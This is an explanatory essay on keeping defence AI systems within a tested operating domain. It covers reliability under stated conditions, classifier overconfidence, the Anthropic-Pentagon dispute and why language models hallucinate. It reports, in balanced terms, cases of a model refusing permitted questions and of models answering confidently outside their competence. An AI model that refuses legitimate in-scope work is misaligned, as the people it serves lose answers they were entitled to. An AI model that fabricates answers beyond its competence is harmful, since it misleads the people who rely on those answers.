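# Keeping AI systems within a defined operating domain: reliability in defence use and the risk of answers outside a model's competence

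## What an operating domain is

An operating domain is the written set of tasks, inputs, conditions and users for which an organisation has approved an AI system. For software that examines aerial pictures, it might name the sensor, the altitude, the seasons and the types of vehicle. For a program that answers questions, it might name the subjects, the reference documents and the people who may ask. Anything else is out of domain. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers must state on which roads and in what weather a car may drive itself. It has since spread to aviation and to AI systems in general.

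Armed forces have their own reasons to care about operating domains, because they work in places that nobody photographed in advance, against opponents who try to make conditions unfamiliar. An AI system that did well in testing may do badly there, but it will usually keep producing answers.

### Two example systems

Two hypothetical systems serve as examples throughout. One is an image model that labels vehicles in aerial pictures. It is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one label from a fixed list: say tank, truck, armoured carrier or car. At its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. In use, the network turns the pixels of a new picture into one score z for each label, and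 a last step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program assigns each listed label a probability, outputs the label with the highest one, and often reports that probability as its confidence. Since the probabilities must add up to one over the listed labels, which are all types of vehicle, the program also labels a picture of a fishing boat as one of those vehicles, unless the developers have added a way to reject it.

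The other system is a language model that uses technical manuals to answer mechanics' questions about vehicle maintenance. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token across a very large general collection of text, which is why a maintenance assistant can also discuss medicine or write verse.

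An operator can steer the model towards one job with a system prompt or fine-tuning. A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of every user's question, such as an instruction to answer only questions about the listed vehicles. The model processes this text as part of its input, and its weights don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand maintenance questions with approved answers.

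### Reliability under stated conditions

Engineers define reliability as a probability: the chance that an item does its job without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Adams, in *Reliability*, a short NASA note, counts four parts in the definition (probability, intended function, time and conditions) and treats a reliability statement as complete only when it has all four. His example is a radio navigation set with a reliability of 0.9991 of operating as its requirements document prescribes for the next 10 hours in flight. Without the flight, the hours or the document, 0.9991 would tell a buyer nothing. Where running time makes little sense, a count of demands can replace it, as with a car starter. That suits both example systems, which handle one picture or one question at a time. For a model f, then,

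R(C) = P( f(X) is correct, given that input X arises under conditions C )

and there is no R without a C. Suppose that the image model labels 95% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 40% in snow. On a test set with one snowy picture in ten it scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 89.5%. In a winter when half the pictures show snow, the same model with the same weights scores 67.5%. A supplier who quotes 89.5% has described the mix of test pictures as much as the model.

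A 2021 US Air Force experiment is a more extreme example. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reported that an experimental target-recognition program did well under perfect conditions but performed badly after a subtle change. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the program had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and the Air Force then set it to find several missiles from almost overhead. Military Times later wrote that its accuracy was roughly 25%, while the 90% was the program's own confidence rating, not a measured success rate. All of this rests on the remarks of one general, Daniel Simpson, and a 2021 experiment is a poor guide to how well current recognisers perform. Still, the case shows that the same program can do well in some viewing conditions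 and badly in others.

Reliability over time also depends on conditions. Probasco (2022), writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Defense Department's principle of "explicit, well-defined uses" with the engineering definition of reliability, and prefers the engineering definition because it requires consistency. Her example is a model that recognises mobile missile carriers, which it might confuse with passenger buses. If it is right 99.99% of the time when new, its accuracy must not fall to 98% later. A fielded model's weights do not wear out as a bearing does, so if nobody has altered the model or the software around it, such a fall points to a change in its inputs, perhaps because of new camouflage, another season or a dirty lens. Keeping such a model reliable therefore largely means using it within the conditions under which it was tested.

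### The origin in automated driving

The car industry calls this set of conditions an "operational design domain". SAE International, an association of engineers, uses the term in its standard J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats the definition from J3016's June 2018 edition: the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include, among others, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph.

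Under the standard, each feature has its own domain, and one car may have several features with different domains. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the version of J3016 that SAE issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, describes a traffic-jam feature that does all the driving in dense traffic on a motorway. When the traffic clears, the car has left the feature's domain and a human driver must take over. The standard calls this response fallback. At Levels 4 and 5, the automated system must be able to manage the fallback itself by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop.

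Guidance from the University of York requires a developer to show that the vehicle operates safely within the domain's defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show enough safety within those conditions may have to narrow them. A list of conditions that nothing checks during use meets only part of these requirements.

Aviation already had a similar concept in the flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed for an aircraft. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use one to show what happens when a trained model takes over part of a component's job. In their illustration, a take-off component is specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above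 it. The designers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they limit the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the rest of the component has to handle the lower ones. The speed limit has a different problem, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or the specification has a gap that will be discovered only in operation.

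*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies the term to AI systems in general, where it means the environment their developers had in mind. A self-driving car has one task that it performs in varying conditions, but a language model will attempt any task that someone can type, so its operating domain must specify the permitted tasks and users as well as the conditions.

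### Approval, training data and competence

An operating domain records a decision, and it is easy to mistake for two other boundaries that nobody decided on in the same way.

The first is the boundary of the training distribution, the pattern of inputs from which the training data came. An input unlike that data is out-of-distribution. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the operational design domain as a description at a fairly high level of meaning, such as "daylight" or "motorway", whereas a distribution can concern individual pixels. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also distinguishes "in-domain" from "in-distribution". Many other writers make this distinction less carefully, and "OOD" can stand for out-of-domain or out-of-distribution.

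The other is competence, the set of inputs on which a model in fact performs to the required standard, whether or not anyone has approved them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, defined a strict form of it, the model scope:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for input x, so the scope contains every input that model f answers correctly. Testers can only sample the scope, because determining it in full would require the true answer to every possible input. The scope is also specific to one model, so retraining changes it without changing the written domain.

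Each pair of boundaries can disagree in two directions.

| Inside | Outside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Competence | A mechanic asks for a torque setting on an approved truck, and the language model gives the figure for an older variant. |
| Competence | Operating domain | A mechanic asks the same model how to treat a minor burn, and gets a correct answer to a question outside its approved subjects. |
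| Operating domain | Distribution | The approval covers snow, but every training picture dates from summer. |
| Distribution | Operating domain | The training pictures include night-time infrared images, and the approval covers daylight only. |
| Distribution | Competence | A truck looks much like thousands in the training set, and the image model labels it a tank. |
| Competence | Distribution | A light haze appears in no training picture, and the image model labels the vehicle correctly anyway. |

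Guérin and colleagues found many examples of the cases in the last two rows. One of their image classifiers mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 pictures used to train it, the most familiar inputs it could receive. On test pictures it was right 93.7% of the time. As they brightened the pictures in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step marks the point where the pictures stop resembling the training data, and even at the last one the classifier was right more than a third of the time. A correct answer is impossible for some inputs, however, such as a picture of a frog given to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog".

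More recent work applies all three boundaries to a single system. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their written domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a defined cone of approach positions and angles. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in an existing training set, about 64%, fell inside this cone, and they removed the rest before training.

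On 2,212 ordinary test images, the detector made an error on about 20%. A check of the aircraft's position and angles against the approved cone rejected roughly a fifth of those images. Calculated from the published figures, the error rate was about 22% among the rejected images and just under 20% among the accepted ones. In this experiment, being inside the cone barely predicted whether the detector would be right. The images were synthetic, the check did not cover weather, and the scoring was strict about the exact position of the runway, so the numbers do not carry over to other systems. Dario and colleagues also added heavy noise to the images without changing the recorded positions. Errors rose to 82%, and a check that looked only at position could not have detected the change.

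The image model's training pictures may cover little more than its job, but the language model behind the maintenance assistant was trained on general text that covers medicine, law, cookery and much else. Most forbidden questions therefore lie well inside its training distribution, and it will answer many of them correctly, as it does for the mechanic with the burn. But nobody responsible for the system has measured how often its medical advice is good, and the mechanic, who has learned to trust it on torque settings, cannot tell from the answer whether the advice is good.

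## Deciding whether a defence system should be restricted

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, recommended that the US Defense Department commit to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For reliability, its *AI Principles* called for every system to have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" and for the department to test the system's safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as it stayed in service.

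The board also wanted systems that could detect when they had left their domain, and then either ask a human operator for guidance or stop. It thought this was important for high-risk purposes in immature fields, and less important where the risk is low and the technology well tried. It warned that defining the domain "can be incredibly difficult" for some systems, such as those that keep learning in service. This is one reason why traditional testing is not enough for them.

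*DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) reported that the department adopted five principles in February 2020. But the department's version of the reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", and NATO's 2021 AI strategy similarly refers to use cases. A use need not include any conditions. "Identify military vehicles in aerial pictures" is an explicit and fairly well-defined use for the image model, but it leaves out the sensor, the altitude and the season. A supplier who tested the model only on summer pictures could claim to have tested it within its defined use. That claim would be harder to make under the board's wording, because a domain of use raises the question of where the model will be used and on what inputs.

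The looser wording has some merit. Commanders know what they want a system to do long before they know where they will take it. A programme office can also write the conditions into the definition of a use, though the wording doesn't require this.

### Whether the US principle still stands

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a memo setting out a new AI strategy for the department, which has called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order. The memo (Department of War, 2026) neither names nor rescinds the five principles, but several of its orders could weaken them. Hegseth told the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not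 in statute. The reliability principle is departmental policy, so the board can apparently waive it.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called the ethics principles "conspicuously absent" from the strategy. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* inferred from the order that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Neither article reported that the department had formally withdrawn the principles.

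The link to the ethical principles is firmer for weapons. According to a Department of War summary, the 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires AI in those systems to be consistent with the principles. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. The 2023 requirement stands until a new text replaces it.

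Trump gave that order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also makes assurance one of four pillars of national security AI. The memorandum's definition of reliability is close to the engineering one and includes the words "under given conditions". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum as a more cautious stance, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, objected that it names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. Their objection is a little harsh, since Trump did tell the intelligence and defence chiefs to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, though these will be of little use without people to apply them.

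The principle is still a written policy that nobody has publicly withdrawn, but a board can probably waive it. Anyone who wants a particular system to have an operating domain would do better to write the domain into that system's own requirements and approval, which the January memo does not forbid, than to rely on the policy.

### The argument for restriction

The argument does not depend on US policy. It can be set out as four premises:

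1. A test result is evidence only about conditions like those that the testers sampled.
2. War produces conditions that nobody sampled.
3. An opponent can produce such conditions on purpose.
4. Operators often cannot tell from an answer that the system has left the conditions of its tests.

If all four hold, an organisation that lets a system answer every question will act on some answers whose reliability nobody has measured, without knowing which ones.

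If nobody has tested a model in certain conditions, we lack evidence that it will work there, though it may well do so. Many models have failed in such conditions. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, point to models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that worked well until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. They also describe a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures. If it was trained on Houston, it will not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. A military force may have to move between such places at short notice.

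An opponent makes the problem worse because it can influence the inputs. The Defense Innovation Board was worried about adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make a model fail. An enemy can also cause many failures without knowing anything about neural networks. Once its soldiers notice that vehicles covered with branches survive longer, they will cover all of them, and the share of unfamiliar images will rise for as long as the trick works.

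The premise about operators is the weakest because, as Probasco and colleagues concede, people can sometimes easily see that a system is doing badly. An analyst who looks at the same picture as the image model may notice that it has labelled a barn as a tank. A mechanic who asks a language model for a torque setting is less able to spot an error, because the model will usually give some figure and a wrong one looks just like a right one. Kane and Chaudhry see the same danger in targeting, where people may defer too much to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates.

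The premises also do not establish that the system should refuse, because an organisation could instead test more widely, attach a warning to answers in untested conditions, or rely less on each answer. Restriction is the better choice when wider testing would take too long and people in a hurry would ignore the warning. It also requires a fallback that performs better than the model would.

### How a few outside inputs dominate the errors

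Suppose that a system is right 97% of the time inside its operating domain and 40% of the time outside it, and that 10% of its inputs come from outside. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.913

or 91.3%, which many buyers would accept. Out of 1,000 inputs, the system gets 27 wrong among the 900 inside the domain and 60 wrong among the 100 outside. That tenth of the inputs therefore causes 60 of the 87 errors, or 69%.

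A scope gate is a component that decides whether an input or an answer lies inside the operating domain. It could remove many of these errors, but it would also remove some correct answers. The table compares three versions of the same system. The imperfect gate refuses 5% of the inputs inside the domain (false rejection) and lets through 20% of those outside it (false acceptance). For simplicity, we assume that the gate's mistakes are independent of the model's.

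| Per 1,000 inputs | No gate | Perfect gate | Imperfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs answered | 1,000 | 900 | 875 |
| Wrong answers | 87 | 27 | about 38 |
| Error rate among answers | 8.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Correct answers lost | 0 | 40 | about 76 |
| Inputs left to the fallback | 0 | 100 | 125 |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the answers are for. Let a be the model's accuracy on some group of inputs, b the benefit of a correct answer, c the cost of a wrong one, and v the value of whatever the fallback delivers. The system should answer only if

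a·b − (1 − a)·c > v

If the fallback has no value, so that v is zero, a system with 40% accuracy should answer only when the benefit of a correct answer is more than 1.5 times the harm of a wrong one. At 97% accuracy, answering is justified even if the harm of a wrong answer is up to 32 times the benefit of a correct one. The maintenance assistant should decline readily because it has a good fallback: the mechanic can open the manual. A system that warns a crew of an incoming missile may have no fallback, and a false alarm may do little harm compared with a missed attack, so it might be right to let that system keep issuing warnings at 40% accuracy.

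The 10% share of inputs from outside the domain is the figure most likely to change. If an opponent raises it to half, overall accuracy falls to 68.5%, and those inputs account for 95% of the errors.

In practice, the 40% is the doubtful figure, because testers concentrate on the domain and may never measure performance outside it. The calculation also assumes that the system performs well inside the boundary and poorly outside it. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues made errors at nearly the same rate inside and outside its approved cone of positions, so rejecting its answers from outside the cone would have discarded correct ones and barely reduced the error rate among the rest.

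### Whether leaving the domain caused past failures

The three historical military cases that people often cite to argue for restriction are slightly weaker examples than they seem.

The US Air Force's 2021 experiment with a target-recognition program is the closest example of a failure that a restricted domain could have prevented. The program's low accuracy probably came from the change in viewing angle and number of missiles, though the public evidence is thin. A domain limited to single missiles at oblique angles would have excluded the new pictures, if something had enforced it. The program was also overconfident, so its own confidence rating could not have enforced the limit.

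Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects of military interest in imagery and other data, recognised tanks much less well in snow. Whether snow was outside its operating domain depends on what its approval covered. If the approval included snow, the system failed inside its domain, and the remedy would have been more snowy training pictures or a narrower approval. If not, its users had taken it outside its domain. A programme office can tell which happened only if it has written down the approved conditions, because an accuracy figure alone doesn't show what they were.

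The Patriot, an air-defence missile system, did the most harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system followed programmed rules rather than using a trained model of the modern kind. The Defense Science Board, another panel of Pentagon advisers, later criticised its largely automatic operating mode, which suited heavy missile attacks, whereas the batteries in Iraq faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. To that extent, the army was using the system in the wrong mode for the conditions. But the board also found fault with the identification of friendly aircraft and with the crews' picture of what was around them. Those weaknesses would have been dangerous in the intended conditions too, so it is unclear whether a better-enforced domain would have prevented the deaths.

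These cases show that operating conditions matter a great deal. They are much weaker evidence that a written and enforced domain would have prevented the harm, and the argument for restriction depends more on its premises than on these cases.

### Tasks that do not belong in any domain

Probasco and colleagues, who write about software that helps commanders make decisions, start from the task rather than the conditions. They want commanders to ask how well a system's scope is defined, meaning what it should and should not be used for. One of their examples of a tight scope is a tool that uses an image to work out which areas an observer at a given point, such as a sniper, can see. Users can check its output against the terrain, and few would be tempted to use it for anything else.

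Prediction deserves much more suspicion. Probasco and colleagues note that weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even though forecasters have long records, good instruments and well-understood physics. People trying to predict uprisings and enemy attacks have none of these advantages. Probasco and colleagues would therefore give extra scrutiny to any system that predicts events, unless it relies on known physical laws and directly applicable data, as in calculating where a ballistic missile will land.

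Some uncertainty remains however good the data are. After enough tosses of a fair coin, an observer can be almost certain that the chance of heads is 50%, but still can't predict the next toss. According to Probasco and colleagues, questions such as where the enemy will move next are partly of this kind. A single confident answer to such a question is the wrong kind of output under any conditions, so restricting the system to particular seasons or fronts won't help. The organisation can exclude the question, or ask the system for probabilities and leave the judgement to a person.

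Language models raise the problem of breadth again. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, look up facts about countries, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to uncrewed vehicles. They do not object in principle to using language models in decision support, but they fear that without clear limits on what has passed testing, operators will use such a system for tasks nobody has validated it for, and that its conversational manner will encourage this.

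The label "AI" gives little help in deciding whether to restrict a defence system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critics and regulators should name the particular military system they mean, because one kind of system may not have the faults of another. They add that the system alone rarely determines whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on use usually matter far more. A decision to restrict therefore has to be made for a particular system in a particular use.

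### The case against restriction

The Pentagon's largest experiment with language models, by contrast, is GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. When the department announced it in December 2025, it planned to give access to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the portal began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. The ChatGPT version supports unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

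Nobody could list in advance everything that so many people will want from such an assistant. A clerk who asks for help with an unusual letter will read the draft before sending it, so a bad draft wastes a few minutes. A refusal wastes about as much time, and frequent refusals would drive people to tools that the department doesn't control. In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board suggested that a system might need little or no assurance if nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk.

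That is a good argument for a wide domain in office work but not for having no domain, because a logistics officer can use the same text box to ask how much weight a bridge will bear. A sensible limit for a general assistant might therefore depend more on the consequences of acting on an answer than on the subject of the question. The officer could ask about bridges but could not use the answer as the basis for sending a convoy across one.

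A narrow system also fails when needs change. If the enemy fields a vehicle not on the image model's list, the system has no label for it until someone collects pictures, retrains the model and tests it again. Hegseth stresses the danger of this kind of delay in his strategy memo. He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

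A general model can be useful in defence work. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, within Maven during the 2026 campaign against Iran. The combined system generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure measures the system's output but not how many of the targets were correct.

Kane and Chaudhry also cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models of the time gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions and invented details about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time. The figures are out of date because those models no longer lead. The spread between them is more useful, because it shows how far reliability can vary with the task. A 30-day schedule makes this variation harder to manage, because the last model's tests did not measure the new model's competence.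 The department must either finish new tests within the month or field the model untested. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and work around it, which defeats the purpose of fielding it quickly.

Another alternative to restricting systems is to build ones that cope better with unfamiliar conditions. NSPM-11 includes this aim in its definition of robustness, which covers performance "outside intended operating conditions". Better robustness would narrow the gap between 97% and 40% in the example. But engineers can demonstrate it only in conditions they have tested, and those conditions could then be added to the operating domain. Robustness therefore gives an organisation grounds to widen the domain and some protection against mistakes at its edge.

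Restricting a system does not guarantee its quality either. Wood and colleagues describe the face-recognition system that the company Clearview AI offered to Ukraine. It does one narrow job, but its overall reliability remains unclear. Narrowing a system's job makes it easier to test but does not remove the need for testing.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The strongest objection to restricting a defence system is that a refusal in combat can lead to deaths. In 2026 this objection became central to a lawsuit. Hegseth's January memo called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and for "any lawful use" wording in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic would not accept this for Claude. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that the company objected to two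 possible applications, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline and, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, threatened either to blacklist the company as a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its product. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth issued formal determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both in court.

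Both sides appealed to reliability but meant different things by it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant that they might take wrong actions. The government was worried about refusals, and the Department of War feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would breach its terms of use.

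In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the statutes and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other determination by two votes to one. It held that the department's concern was reasonable and that the second statute, which covers the security of federal supply chains, did not require malice by Anthropic.

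The evidence about the model itself was fairly thin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

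Anthropic asked for reconsideration in October, and 17 former national security officials supported it. On 18 November, the government urged the full appeals court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

The dispute over Anthropic's terms concerned a supplier's limit on use, which is easy to confuse with an operating domain. A supplier sets such a limit by contract, for reasons that may have nothing to do with how well the product works. Anthropic would object to the use of its model for mass surveillance even if the model were very good at it. An operating domain is an engineering limit. The organisation responsible for the system sets it based on test results, and can widen it when the results improve. The two limits can coincide, as they partly did over autonomous weapons, where Amodei gave poor reliability as a reason for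 a contractual ban.

A contract that allows any lawful use removes the supplier's limits but lets the customer set its own. The Pentagon can insist on such a contract for a language model and still approve it only for maintenance questions about three types of truck. But suppliers may not clearly distinguish their own limits from the customer's. The former officials warned in their brief that no company can promise safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. A supplier worried about this might also leave out the checks that keep a model inside its tested domain.

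The government's worry about refusals is fair whoever wins the case. If the approved maintenance assistant refuses to explain how to disarm a vehicle's fire-suppression system because the question sounds dangerous, the mechanic doesn't get an answer that the operating domain was meant to cover. Testers have to count this false rejection alongside wrong answers, whether the supplier's training or the operator's own scope gate caused it.

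## How a large model comes to answer outside its competence

Models usually answer questions outside their competence because their developers built in no alternative to answering, or because training made the alternative less likely than an answer. These causes arise at different stages, from how the model calculates its output to the last round of fine-tuning, and an organisation that buys a finished model can change only some of them.

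### Forced choice at the output

An image classifier can answer outside its competence because the softmax makes the probabilities of its listed labels add up to one, whatever the picture shows. If a model has only three labels, none of them for barns, and receives a picture of a barn, it still divides all the probability among those three labels.

| Label | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
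| Tank | 2.0 | 7.39 | 78.6% |
| Truck | 0.5 | 1.65 | 17.5% |
| Car | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3.9% |

The program reports a tank with 79% confidence. That figure only rates the tank against the truck and the car, and does not measure whether the picture shows any of the three.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering all three equally, to −8, −9.5 and −11, would shrink every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. A network could therefore give every label a weak score, and the probabilities wouldn't show it. Developers can add a label for "none of these", but they must then train the network on barns, boats and whatever else might turn up, and they can't collect examples of everything.

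### Confidence far from the training data

A common kind of neural network can become more confident as its inputs become stranger, so an operator cannot rely on discarding answers with a probability below 90% to remove the unreliable ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

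Each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the network is a linear function plus a constant. These patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each label's score then changes linearly with α. The score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of its label approaches one.

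With two labels, the probability of the higher-scoring label is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g is its lead in score. If, for example, g equals α, the probability is 73% at α = 1, 95% at α = 3 and more than 99.99% at α = 10, even though the input at α = 10 may resemble nothing in the training data.

The theorem requires that no two labels have identical slopes, which is almost always true, and that inputs can grow without limit, which is false for pictures because a pixel has a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on pictures. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on random noise. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs would also have accepted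 78% of the house numbers.

A simpler classifier for handwritten digits behaved better. Its confidence averaged 99% on digits and 46% on noise, and a threshold chosen in the same way rejected all the noise. But its confidence averaged 82% on handwritten letters, and 37% of them would have passed the threshold. Letters are near out-of-domain inputs for such a system because they look like digits but differ in meaning, whereas noise is far from digits in both form and meaning.

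Hein and colleagues then trained the networks to assign equal probability to every label when shown noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on house numbers dropped from 80% to 26%. For the classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with different subjects, it stayed at 76%. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proved that adding an extra class of a particular design stops confidence in the original labels from growing without limit. That guarantee is useful for inputs very far from the training data, but a barn in an aerial photograph isn't that far away, and neither were the missiles on which the Air Force's program was overconfident.

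### Facts that appear once in the training text

Unlike the classifier, a language model can decline to answer, because its softmax runs over tokens and it can always produce the tokens for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

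Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict general text, leads to hallucinations even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof connects writing true statements with sorting true from false. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Make a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random. Then use the model to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of the mixture that this procedure sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes, then

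err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The sorting can go wrong in two ways. The first is that some errors may lie above the threshold. Each of these has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so their share of E can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of them.

Some valid statements may lie below the threshold. Suppose the model gives statements below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors make up the rest. Adding the two cases gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half the mixture, and δ is the actual difference between the model's total and the training distribution's.

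Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would fit the training text better, and training tends to make such improvements. The middle term is small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. When both terms are small, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must write some false ones.

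How well a model can tell true statements from false ones depends on the kind of fact. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if the training text states it. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. They show that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact occurs once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

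The exact version subtracts a further term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a share of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% for a billion examples, 8% for a million and zero for 10,000. The theorem therefore applies to general pretraining but gives no guarantee about a small collection of vehicle manuals.

Torque settings are partly arbitrary. A bolt's size and material narrow the range but don't determine the exact figure, so a wrong setting can look reasonable. The setting for a common truck may appear in hundreds of documents, while the setting for a rare variant may appear in only one.

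Kalai and colleagues state most of the argument's limits. It treats every statement as either valid or wrong, so a torque setting that is off by 1% counts the same as one that would strip the thread. It also describes models straight after pretraining. Later training can break the match between the model's probabilities and the text, and the bound may then no longer hold. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle. For example, a program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

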